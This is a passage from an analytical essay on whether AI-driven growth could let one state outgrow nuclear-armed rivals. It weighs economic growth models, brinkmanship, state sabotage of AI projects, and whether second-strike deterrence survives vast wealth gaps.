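When A and B are both 2, output is 1. If machines could do an infinite amount of A, output would rise only to 2, because people would still do B at the old speed.

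The two economists fit a larger version of this model to American data since 1950 and run it forward. If automation by AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. At that rate, a lead of 60 to 40 would barely change. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, output explodes, but not until about 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains to come only once machines can do the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

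These dates are rough, because the draft is preliminary and the economists used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic." Their model also supports part of Davidson's argument, since growth explodes in it once machines can do every task. Davidson starts from an AI that can already do all mental and physical work, while the economists ask how long it would take to reach that point. If it takes more than 30 years, nuclear rivals have time to replace their submarines and missiles before the leader pulls away.

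### A threat with no obvious moment

The Forethought essay leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A nuclear-armed laggard could try, but it would have trouble deciding when. A government can promise to retaliate against an invasion, which begins on a particular day, but there is no comparably clear event to forbid when a rival's growth rate rises from 10 to 11 per cent.

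The United States has already faced a slow version of this problem. China's share of world output has grown from about 2 per cent in 1990 to nearly 20 per cent. The United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal throughout, but it never threatened war to stop Chinese growth, and for most of that time it encouraged trade with China. The comparison is imperfect because China's growth did not endanger the American deterrent.

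*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions two cases in which people considered attacking a rising rival before it became too strong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though historians dispute whether he wanted an attack or only the threat of one. In the early 1960s, the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the United States let the rival build its arsenal.

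Whether a laggard would threaten war depends on what it expects to happen after it falls behind. In the brinkmanship model, suppose the laggard demands that the leader slow down. The leader would lose 20 by slowing down, and either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, so the leader would tolerate a risk of war of up to 20 per cent. If the laggard expects to keep a working deterrent, it might lose only 10 by being outgrown, so it would tolerate a risk of 9 per cent and give way first. If it expects to lose its deterrent as well and puts the loss at 50, it would tolerate 33 per cent, and the leader would give way first.

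A leader that wants to outgrow its rivals peacefully therefore has a good reason to leave their submarines alone. But the commitment problem arises again, because the leader would have to convince its rivals that it would still leave them alone once it was ten times richer.

The laggard also has to act on a forecast. In the growth table, the leader's share rises by only 7 percentage points in the first ten years, which could look like an ordinary boom. It rises by the same amount in the last 11 months. By the time the trend is obvious, it may be too late to respond. A government that threatened nuclear war early on would be basing the threat on a prediction that many economists reject.

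Sabotage is a less drastic way to act early. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would begin with spying, then escalate to hidden damage, such as insiders tampering with training data, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. They think this threat already restrains any state that seeks an AI monopoly, because data centres are hard to defend and building them underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction.

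Oscar Delaney is less sure in his IAPS review of the idea. He agrees that there is no clear line, since the United States could add computing power gradually, but he points out that vague threats can still deter. NATO has no exact rule for which Russian drones it will shoot down, yet Russia would probably send more if it knew NATO would never shoot. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, which puts the chance of all three at about 25 per cent. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia cannot compete in AI.

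Delaney defines serious sabotage as a delay of at least six months. A six-month delay would wipe out the lead in Kokotajlo's scenario but make little difference to a country 14 years ahead. Sabotage would also come too late once the leader had robot factories all over its territory.

### Whether the arsenal still protects an outgrown state

Sam Winter-Levy wrote to Davidson that economic growth cannot bring complete dominance while nuclear deterrence holds. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended heavily on the size of its population and economy. A second-strike force breaks that connection, and North Korea shows that a nuclear state can survive a very wide economic gap. On this view, a nuclear state can still refuse demands that affect its vital interests, however far a rival outgrows it. Davidson agreed that leaving this out was an oversight.

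The opposing claim is that a nuclear arsenal protects a country only temporarily. A leader with most of the world's output would also gain better technology, and could eventually find its rivals' nuclear-armed submarines or afford defences that are now far too expensive.

The earlier estimate was that interceptors in orbit would cost about 50 times as much as the missiles they stopped, even if they were as cheap to build as SpaceX's Starlink satellites. In year 19 of the growth table, the leader is 11 times as rich as the laggard. If both spend the same share of their output on missiles or interceptors, the laggard can still add missiles faster than the leader can counter them. By year 19.9 the leader is about 100 times as rich and can counter missiles faster than the laggard can add them. The laggard could respond by spending ten times as large a share of its output as the leader does. The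 leader would then have to be 500 times as rich, which takes only another month in the equation.

No shipyard or missile factory could keep up with the pace of those last months, and the leader would need time to turn its output into interceptors. Rivals would also see a build-up on this scale, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this would probably give them more time to respond.

Wealth helps the leader most where cost is the main obstacle, as it is for missile defence, and much less where the leader does not know what to buy. A country 100 times as rich could fill the ocean with sensors and still not hear a quiet submarine. The claim that a deterrent survives at any income ratio is therefore most plausible for a state with quiet submarines, and least plausible for one with a few dozen missiles that a rich rival could shoot down.

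Moving into space might weaken even a deterrent that the leader could neither destroy nor intercept. One reader of Davidson's essay suggested that a leader with most of its industry and many of its people off the planet would have little to fear from missiles. If nine-tenths of what it valued were out of reach, its expected loss in a nuclear war would fall from 100 to 10, and it would narrowly win the contest over the disputed island. But until it had moved all of that into space, its launch sites, factories and people would still be within range of the laggard's missiles.
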